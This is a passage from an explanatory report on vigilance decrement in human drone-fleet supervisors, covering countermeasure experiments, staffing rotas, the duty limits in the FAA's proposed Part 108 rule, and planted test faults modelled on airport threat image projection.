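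At the slow event rate, accuracy seemed to change differently over time in the three groups (p = 0.025). It fell steadily in the group without a countermeasure. The soldiers with the camera declined similarly, then improved in the last 15 minutes. Those with the light got worse for an hour, then improved over the next. But none of the 24 individual comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At the fast rate, the groups did not differ significantly. Neither countermeasure significantly affected response times at either rate.

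Kelley and colleagues fairly called the results inconclusive "at best". Even a comparison of five people with ten would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, roughly twice what psychologists call large. The timing of the improvements is also odd, because the soldiers got their light just before each two-hour watch, so a benefit should have appeared early, not in the second hour. The camera group's late improvement could be an end effect, like the recovery of the students who could see that their mission was nearly over.

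A secondary task can also cause misses. In Casner and Schooler's study, airline pilots missed far more altitude callouts when they were talking or operating equipment. Steering a camera carries a similar risk because it draws the eyes away from the map. A better secondary task, such as recording each drone's battery charge halfway through its flight, would make supervisors look at the information that reveals faults. But they could still come to record the numbers routinely, without thinking about them.

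### Chimes on a schedule

Mkrtchyan and colleagues used chimes to try to give people the habit of Hart's second-best performer, who had repeatedly turned away from a political argument to check his mission. Nine students each did one four-hour session with chimes and one without, in random order. The chimes sounded like a doorbell and played through wireless headphones, so participants could hear them anywhere in the room. The time between chimes grew longer and shorter in a regular cycle. Each session had six targets, three of them hostile.

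The chimes had no significant effect on how well the students did, how much work they did or how they divided their attention. Average scores were, if anything, lower with the chimes. Most of the students were already watching the display, and some said they didn't understand why the system kept prompting them to pay attention.

The researchers thought the chimes might have helped the student who was distracted most in the session that used them (31% of the time). He was the only one whose attention to the display rose and fell significantly with the number of chimes. He also scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them.

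Neither result is strong evidence. If the chimes did nothing, nine separate tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. The true chance may be higher, because attention and the chime schedule both changed gradually, and two gradual trends can easily correlate by chance.

His score was also lower with chimes than without them. He looked better relative to the group partly because the group's average was lower in the chime sessions. For example, if his score dropped from 2.9 to 2.7 while the average dropped from 3.0 to 2.6, he would move from below average to above it despite doing worse. However, the session with chimes was his first, so inexperience may have hidden a benefit from them.

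The experiment gives an operator no good reason to install chimes, though they could still be useful. With nine people, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, and those people were unusually attentive. But a scheduled chime carries no information about the fleet, and when anomalies are weeks apart, nearly every check it prompts will find nothing wrong.

### Prompts that respond to the supervisor

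An adaptive system would prompt supervisors only when their attention seemed to be slipping. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggested basing alerts on how a person used the system or on mission events. Kelley and colleagues hoped that sensors would eventually detect when an operator was in a poor state, so that software could take over more of the work.

Their own brain recordings suggest this may be far off. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to compare soldiers at 4 and 19 events a minute. Two of the three frequency bands, alpha and beta, showed no difference. The third, theta, was slightly stronger at the faster rate (0.855 against 0.849 on their scale), which contradicted an earlier study. Soldiers who rated the workload higher tended to have more alpha activity, but only at the faster rate. Since two-hour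 averages barely differed even when events were almost five times as frequent, a few minutes of recording are unlikely to show that one supervisor has stopped paying attention.

Kelley and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from Berka and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.68 between an EEG measure of workload and performance. But that correlation comes from high-workload conditions, so the measure may not help detect an operator whose attention has drifted during a quiet period.

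An eye tracker could detect more reliably that a supervisor hasn't looked at the map for a minute. It would catch someone chatting with their back to the screen, but not someone staring at the map while thinking about something else. Jenkins's finding suggests measuring response times instead. If quick responses to a light are associated with good detection, several slow responses in a row could trigger a prompt or a break. But response times vary for many reasons, and the test itself would interrupt the supervisor. People can also respond to frequent requests without much thought, as the soldiers who rated their workload every two minutes mostly gave the same rating each time.

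False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed lapses. Suppose a supervisor is inattentive for 10% of an eight-hour shift, or 48 minutes out of 480. A detector checks once a minute, flags 80% of the inattentive minutes, and wrongly flags 10% of the attentive ones. It would produce about 38 justified prompts and 43 unjustified ones, or one prompt roughly every six minutes. The supervisor would already be paying attention during more than half of them, like the students who couldn't understand the chimes. If the detector wrongly flagged only 2% of attentive minutes, it would produce about nine unjustified prompts in the shift.

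Even with a detector that accurate, supervisors who get adaptive prompts might do better than those who get none just because they were interrupted. Researchers would therefore have to compare adaptive prompts with the same number of prompts given at random times. An adaptive break also requires someone free to take over at short notice, so a company would still have to staff for relief.

### A rota for three supervisors

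Suppose a company wants no supervisor to watch for more than 30 minutes at a time. Three supervisors could take turns with one fleet of ten drones, each watching for half an hour, then spending half an hour on other duties and half an hour resting. Over an eight-hour shift, the company would pay for 24 hours of staff time, of which eight would go to monitoring, eight to other duties and eight to rest.

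The three could also share two fleets, with two people watching and one resting at any time. The table compares this with simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Paid hours per fleet in an 8-hour shift | Longest monitoring without a rest | Handovers per fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no relief | 8 | 8 hours | 0 |
| Two supervisors alternate on one fleet | 16 | 30 minutes | 15 |
| Three supervisors take turns on one fleet | 24 | 30 minutes | 15 |
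| Three share two fleets and change fleets every 30 minutes | 12 | 60 minutes | 15 |
| Three share two fleets and spend an hour on each | 12 | 60 minutes | 7 or 8 |

Staffing cost depends heavily on whether switching to another fleet counts as a break. If it does, three people can cover two fleets in half-hour watches. Otherwise, each of them is monitoring for an hour at a time, and the company needs four people to limit that to 30 minutes. Evidence from people with several tasks makes it risky to assume that switching fleets is enough.

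Each handover also loses information. The outgoing supervisor may remember that one drone's battery was draining a little fast, or that gusts had been getting stronger for ten minutes, but the incoming supervisor sees only the current numbers. With handovers every 30 minutes and flights averaging 11 minutes, about 37% of flights would change supervisors partway through. The lost history of an individual flight soon stops mattering, because even the longest of these delivery flights lasts only about 18 minutes. Knowledge of the weather, or of a drone that keeps having the same problem, stays useful for longer. Handovers would affect long surveillance flights more.

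Handovers could cancel the benefit of breaks. Suppose that the detection rate starts at 90%, falls evenly to 80% over the first half hour and then stays there. This 10-point drop is close to the average loss in Teichner's survey. A supervisor who watches for eight hours without relief would average about 80.3%. Supervisors who watch for 30 minutes at a time and recover completely between turns would average 85%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points.

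Now suppose that everyone's detection is 30 points lower for a few minutes after they sit down, because they don't yet know the state of the fleet. This happens once a shift with a single supervisor and 16 times with the rota. If it takes two minutes to catch up, the rota is still ahead by 2.8 points. If it takes five minutes, the advantage disappears. Under these assumptions, the break-even time in minutes is half the decline in percentage points. If supervisors' detection falls by only two points, as it might if they resemble baggage screeners, the rota makes detection worse unless people catch up within a minute.

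An overlap would reduce the loss. If the incoming supervisor watched alongside the outgoing one for five minutes, 15 handovers would take 75 minutes of staff time per shift. This is easy when three people cover one fleet, but harder when they switch between two fleets every half hour, because the person moving to the second fleet is still responsible for the first. Spending an hour on each fleet avoids the problem, since every incoming supervisor has then just had a break. A display that shows expected battery charge beside the actual charge would also help, because the incoming supervisor would have less history to learn.

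Even without handover losses, the benefit would be expensive in a very reliable fleet. The invented fleet of ten aircraft, without alert software, has 0.08 anomalies per shift, so a gain of 4.7 points would catch one more anomaly every 267 shifts. With 16 extra paid hours a shift, each additional catch would take about 4,300 paid hours, or about 2,100 if the other duties needed doing anyway. That could be worthwhile if a missed anomaly might cause a drone to fall on someone, but probably not if the drone would land itself safely.

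### Duty limits in the FAA's proposed rule

US regulation may soon set outer limits on such rotas. In its proposal for Part 108, the FAA (2025) described a "predictable and clear pathway" to routine flights beyond visual line of sight, including package delivery. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a company that trains drone pilots, summarizes the proposed duty and rest requirements in section 108.330:

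- at most 14 hours of work a day and 50 a week
- at least 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24
- at least one day off a week

NAAA, the trade association for US agricultural aviation, also reports the 50-hour limit.

These requirements address fatigue more than the vigilance decrement, although they would give people time to sleep, and lost sleep makes the decrement worse. Pilot Institute lists no limit on how long someone may monitor without a break, so a supervisor could spend 14 hours at the display and remain within the listed limits. By comparison, the performance of Mackworth's participants declined after half an hour, and European rules normally stop baggage screeners after 20 minutes.

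The proposed rule also divides responsibility between an operations supervisor, who would have final authority over the whole operation, and a flight coordinator, who would oversee the aircraft in flight and could monitor several at once. The flight coordinator is therefore the closest match to a fleet supervisor. Coordinators would need five hours of operating experience on the model of aircraft they oversee, and another five every 12 months. In the invented fleet, someone who monitored ten aircraft for five hours would have a 95% chance of seeing no anomaly.

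According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer would set the number of aircraft per coordinator and have to state it in its manual. The FAA would separately cap the number of aircraft in operations under a permit, at 100 for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for agriculture. Companies with an operating certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight, would often have no such cap.

Letting manufacturers set the number of aircraft per coordinator makes some sense, because the workload depends on how often their aircraft need help. But a manufacturer could justify a very high number for drones that almost never need help, and coordinators are least likely to expect faults in those drones. The permit caps don't solve this because they apply to the whole operation. A company with 100 delivery drones in the air could assign 50 to each of two coordinators if the manual allowed it.

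Operators would have to report some consequences of missed problems. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* lists unplanned landings, lost control or communication links, and faults that send a drone somewhere it isn't allowed to fly. None of these items includes how long the coordinator had been watching, so the reports wouldn't show whether long watches were causing trouble unless companies also recorded breaks.

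The duty limits could still change. The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, and by law must issue a final rule within 16 months, by December 7, 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, as of December 3, the final rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July 10. The FAA reopened public comments in January, but only on right-of-way and on the equipment that lets aircraft detect one another electronically, so it may not have been planning major changes to the duty hours.

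## Artificial signals and feedback

An operator can add artificial anomalies, since breaks and duty limits don't make real ones more common. Software puts a test event on the display, records whether and how quickly the monitor responds, and shows the monitor the result. It removes the event before it can affect operations.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three purposes for inserting fictional threats into airport X-ray images: to make threats more common, to give screeners feedback, and to measure their performance. Artificial faults could help fleet supervisors in the same ways. A supervisor who encounters a fault every hour has more reason to expect one than someone who encounters one every few weeks. Feedback tells supervisors about misses they would otherwise never discover. Measurement can help indirectly, by showing a company who needs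 more training, and people may try harder if they know the company is measuring their performance.

In 1959 Garvey, Taylor and Newlin wrote about using artificial signals to aid monitoring, as did Baker in 1960. In 1994 Mackie, Wylie and Smith combined artificial signals with feedback to counter the vigilance decrement on sonar watches. The main question is whether people who receive artificial signals also detect more real ones.

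### Do people catch more real signals?

Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes a 1964 experiment by Wilkinson in which people listened for an hour at a time and had to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. Three groups also got 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones, with full feedback, partial feedback or none. The artificial signals improved performance. People detected more real signals with feedback than without it, but they also raised more false alarms. A fourth group's artificial signals were noticeably longer tones. Reece writes that these helped even more, but Wilkinson's abstract contradicts this.

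In an experiment by Reece, the frequency of real signals stayed constant throughout a visual task while artificial signals became more frequent. Participants' criterion held steady and the decrement disappeared. However, Reece describes artificial signals as dummies that people should not report, so the result may not apply to test events that require a response.

Other experiments found no benefit. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, had 80 National Guard trainees watch a ring of lamps that lit up in turn and press a button whenever one failed to light, which happened 12 times an hour. Two groups also had to respond to a separate light in the middle of the ring, and a third had to switch off a loud tone. None of these groups caught more lamp failures than the control group. All four groups caught fewer failures as the 135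 minutes went on, but responses to the extra lights and tones barely declined. A company that planted such obvious events could see steady scores on them while its supervisors missed more and more real faults.

Artificial signals that look real don't always improve detection. Urbach (1995), in *The Use of Artificial Signals and Peak Shift*, gave people 20 minutes to find 40 defects among 2,520 angle-shaped figures. Two groups got another 40 defects, either identical to the original ones or closer in shape to normal figures. Neither group found more of the original defects than the control group.

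The change in frequency may have been too small. Urbach's extra signals raised the share of defects from 1.6% to about 3%. In the formula for the best criterion, doubling the share of signals lowers c by only about 0.24 if d′ is 2.93. But planting many signals could do harm. Reece cites a 1965 study by Budin in which a few dummy signals steadied performance but a large number made the decrement worse.

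In visual-search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people keep a better criterion afterward, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. Becker and colleagues instead scattered single probe trials through the search, which also reduced the low-prevalence effect.

The effect of a burst of artificial signals before a shift might wear off. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley had people practice with signals in either 2% or 18% of events before a longer watch. Those who practiced with more signals detected more during the watch, and the National Academies Press chapter cites several other studies with the same result. But according to Reece, performance declined most when the share of signals in the watch differed from the share in practice. A supervisor who has just trained on a simulator with frequent faults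 might therefore start well and then decline steeply when the real fleet produces none. Spreading test events through the shift should avoid this.

### Feedback

Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or eliminate the decrement on the clock test, according to *The vigilance decrement*. Later results are less consistent. Bergum and Lehr gave trainees a green light for each lamp failure they caught and a red one for each they missed. These trainees did slightly better than a group without feedback, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit because there were only 12 failures in the hour.

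Visits from a superior who gave feedback worked better. In another of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each trainee about four times and pointed out any lamp failures the trainee had missed. These trainees caught significantly more failures over the whole session than trainees who worked alone. The superior's presence may have mattered more than the information.

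Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the informational effects of feedback from its motivational effects. They analyzed data from 119 students who watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and responded when the digits were the same or differed by one. One group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" along with their response time. Another saw happy or angry faces. Only the group that saw words and times responded faster than the students without feedback, and the groups did not differ in hits, false alarms or sensitivity. But detection improved over the session, so there was no decrement for feedback to prevent.

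Diaz and Hancock also summarize a systematic review which found that feedback on accuracy tends to make people more accurate but slower, while feedback on speed tends to make them faster but less accurate. A drone company would have to decide whether speed or accuracy matters more for each kind of problem. Speed matters more for a gust just after takeoff, and accuracy for a battery that is draining a little too fast.

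Without planted events, feedback from ordinary work may make supervisors too reluctant to intervene. *You shall not pass* describes such feedback for people who check identity documents. They find out when they have rejected a genuine ID, because its owner can produce other proof, but they may never learn that they accepted a fake. A fleet supervisor who recalls a healthy drone will soon hear about the late delivery, but may hear nothing about a weak battery they overlooked if the drone gets home.

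Experimenters can correct this imbalance with false feedback. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed targets, and the participants then caught more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A company couldn't do this for long, because supervisors could check the flight logs and would stop believing the feedback. It could instead plant events and tell supervisors when they actually missed one.

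### Threat image projection at airports

The longest-running use of planted signals is at airports. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was introducing threat image projection, hoping to make screeners more diligent. US airport security later used the software daily to evaluate individual officers and plan their training, according to the government web page *Threat Image Projection*. Becker and colleagues report that officers whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

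These results don't show that screeners catch more real weapons, because the hit rates come from planted threats and real ones are too rare to provide a comparison. Becker and colleagues say that planted threats might directly improve detection of rare targets, but that they have so far been used mainly for training and monitoring. The small decline in screeners' performance over a session doesn't show whether planted threats help either, because all the screeners in those studies were getting them.

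The case for using planted threats to measure performance is stronger. At one European airport, screeners' scores on artificial threats predicted how well they did when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 artificial threats per screener gave a fairly reliable score, as long as the threats were hard enough. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative library of threats and warns that scores also depend on the difficulty of the image. A fleet supervisor's score should likewise account for how hard the planted faults were to detect.

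Planted events can also test how people judge alerts. Maguire and Dunn evaluated threat image projection on a checked-baggage machine that raises its own alarms. Screeners had to distinguish real threats from harmless bags that set off the machine, much as a supervisor has to distinguish real alerts from false ones.

### Looser criterion or fewer lapses

Suppose a supervisor's hit rate has fallen from 90% to 75%, as in the earlier example, and the company starts planting events. The effect depends on why the hit rate fell. If the supervisor had become stricter, planted events might lower the threshold to where it was. More impressions of both faulty and normal drones would then exceed it, so hits and false alarms would both rise.

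If the cause is lapses on one look in six, loosening the criterion helps much less. It has no effect on looks when the supervisor isn't attending, so the hit rate can't exceed 83%. The table compares both cases for a two-hour watch with six anomalies and 1,194 looks at normal drones. The criterion shifts by the same amount (0.61) in the first two rows. The third row assumes that planted events halve the lapses without changing the criterion.

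| Problem, and what planting does | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Extra anomalies caught | Extra false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criterion, which loosens | 75% → 90% | 1.2% → 5% | 0.9 | 45 |
| Lapses, but only the criterion loosens | 75% → 81% | 4.2% → 12.5% | 0.35 | 99 |
| Lapses, which become half as common | 75% → 82.5% | 4.2% → 4.6% | 0.45 | 5 |

Each extra catch comes with about 50 additional false reports in the first row, 280 in the second and 11 in the third. A company that counted only hits would miss this difference. The extra false alarms in Wilkinson's experiment suggest that planted signals work at least partly by loosening the criterion. There is less evidence that they prevent lapses. Bergum and Lehr's lights and tones interrupted the trainees 6 or 12 times an hour, which should have brought back wandering attention, but the trainees didn't get better at detecting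 the real signals.

### A scheme for ten delivery drones

No published trial appears to have tested whether planted anomalies reduce vigilance decrement in drone-fleet supervisors. The closest aviation precedent, the study that mixed simulated aircraft into live radar traffic, used them to measure detection rather than improve it. The following design is therefore untested.

The safest way to simulate a fault is to add a phantom drone to the display. Changing the readings of a real drone could hide its true condition, and the FAA's waivers require the control station to show those readings in real time. The phantom would take off, fly a normal route and then develop a fault. Any command the supervisor sent it would not reach any real aircraft. The software would also have to keep the phantom out of the flight plans that the company exchanges with other operators, and the company would presumably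 need the FAA's agreement.

| Anomaly | Can the company fake it on the live display? |
|---|---|
| Battery draining too fast | Yes, on a phantom |
| Drone leaving its route | Yes, if the phantom stays well away from real drones on the map |
| Ground speed falling | Yes, on a phantom |
| Alert for a lost control link | Yes, but sparingly, since too many fake alerts could make people slower to act on real ones |
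| Sudden change in the wind | No, because the supervisor might ground real drones |
| Crewed aircraft entering the area | No, because the right response may be to pause the whole operation |

The last two belong in a simulator. The planted faults should vary, because Chan and Chan's students missed more of the rarer target even when another kind was common. Practice with battery faults may do little to help someone notice a stray drone. The company also can't plant faults nobody has foreseen, which are the ones its alert software is most likely to miss.

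One planted fault an hour is a reasonable starting rate. It's about a tenth of the rate for the baggage screeners in Buser's trial, but far above the invented fleet's one real anomaly per 100 hours. At one look per drone per minute, the share of looks with a fault present would rise from one in 60,000 to about one in 600. For a supervisor who tries to make as few errors as possible and treats planted faults like real ones, the best response criterion, c, would fall from 3.76 to about 2.18. The hit rate on a single look would rise from 1% to about 24%, with less than one false report per shift.

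Test signals should come at unpredictable times. Reece describes an experiment by McGrath and Harabedian in which people learned the pattern of gaps between signals. When short and long gaps were equally common, people became more likely to catch a signal the longer they had waited, but when nearly half the gaps were under a minute, they became less likely to catch one as the wait grew. If a test signal has the same one-in-60 chance of appearing every minute, a supervisor gains nothing by relaxing after one. About 14% of the gaps would then be longer than two hours.

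Eight tests a shift would also make measurement practical. A supervisor would reach 100 tests in 13 shifts. With four tests in each half of a shift, the company could check for a fall in the hit rate from 85% to 75% in about 63 shifts, instead of the 6,250 it would need with real anomalies. The tests would measure how well supervisors detect planted faults, so the result would apply to real faults only if the planted ones were as hard to notice.

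If a real alert occurs during a test, the software should immediately remove the artificial signal and show that the test is over. It shouldn't start a test during a handover, in bad weather or while a supervisor is dealing with a problem. Supervisors should be able to stop all tests with one key.

These rules can't help when the software misses a real fault, so each planted fault should be brief. If each one stays visible for two minutes, eight tests take up 16 minutes of a shift. In the fleet without alert software, a real anomaly would begin during a test about once every 375 shifts. For 25 supervisors who each work 220 shifts a year, that is about 15 times a year. If software catches 99% of anomalies and cancels the test each time, the remaining overlaps would occur about once in seven years.

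Planted faults could lead supervisors to dismiss real ones. At one test an hour, there are 100 planted faults for every real one, so a supervisor who assumes that a fault is a test will nearly always be right. Even one test every ten hours would leave ten planted faults for each real one. If the company made tests rare enough to solve this problem, the tests would lose most of their effect on what supervisors expect.

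Another option is to make responding quick. If flagging a suspicious drone takes ten seconds and there are 100 tests for each real anomaly, supervisors spend about 17 minutes responding to tests per real anomaly. They should treat every fault as real, and the software should have no button for "I think this is a test". If the software reveals a test as soon as the supervisor flags it, however, people may learn to flag a fault and wait for the message. The software can hold back the message until the supervisor has sent the drone home or ordered it to land, so that they practice the whole response.

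The company should also check whether supervisors can recognize the phantoms. In the invented fleet, the alert software raises about one alert per shift on real drones. If supervisors respond more slowly to planted alerts than to those on real drones, they have probably found a cue that identifies the tests.

Paying operators a bonus for each planted fault they catch could be a mistake. Bergum and Lehr paid trainees 20 cents for each signal they detected and took away 20 cents for each miss. The paid trainees did better than an unpaid group for only the first 20 minutes. In a later session without payment, they did worse than the unpaid group during the last hour.
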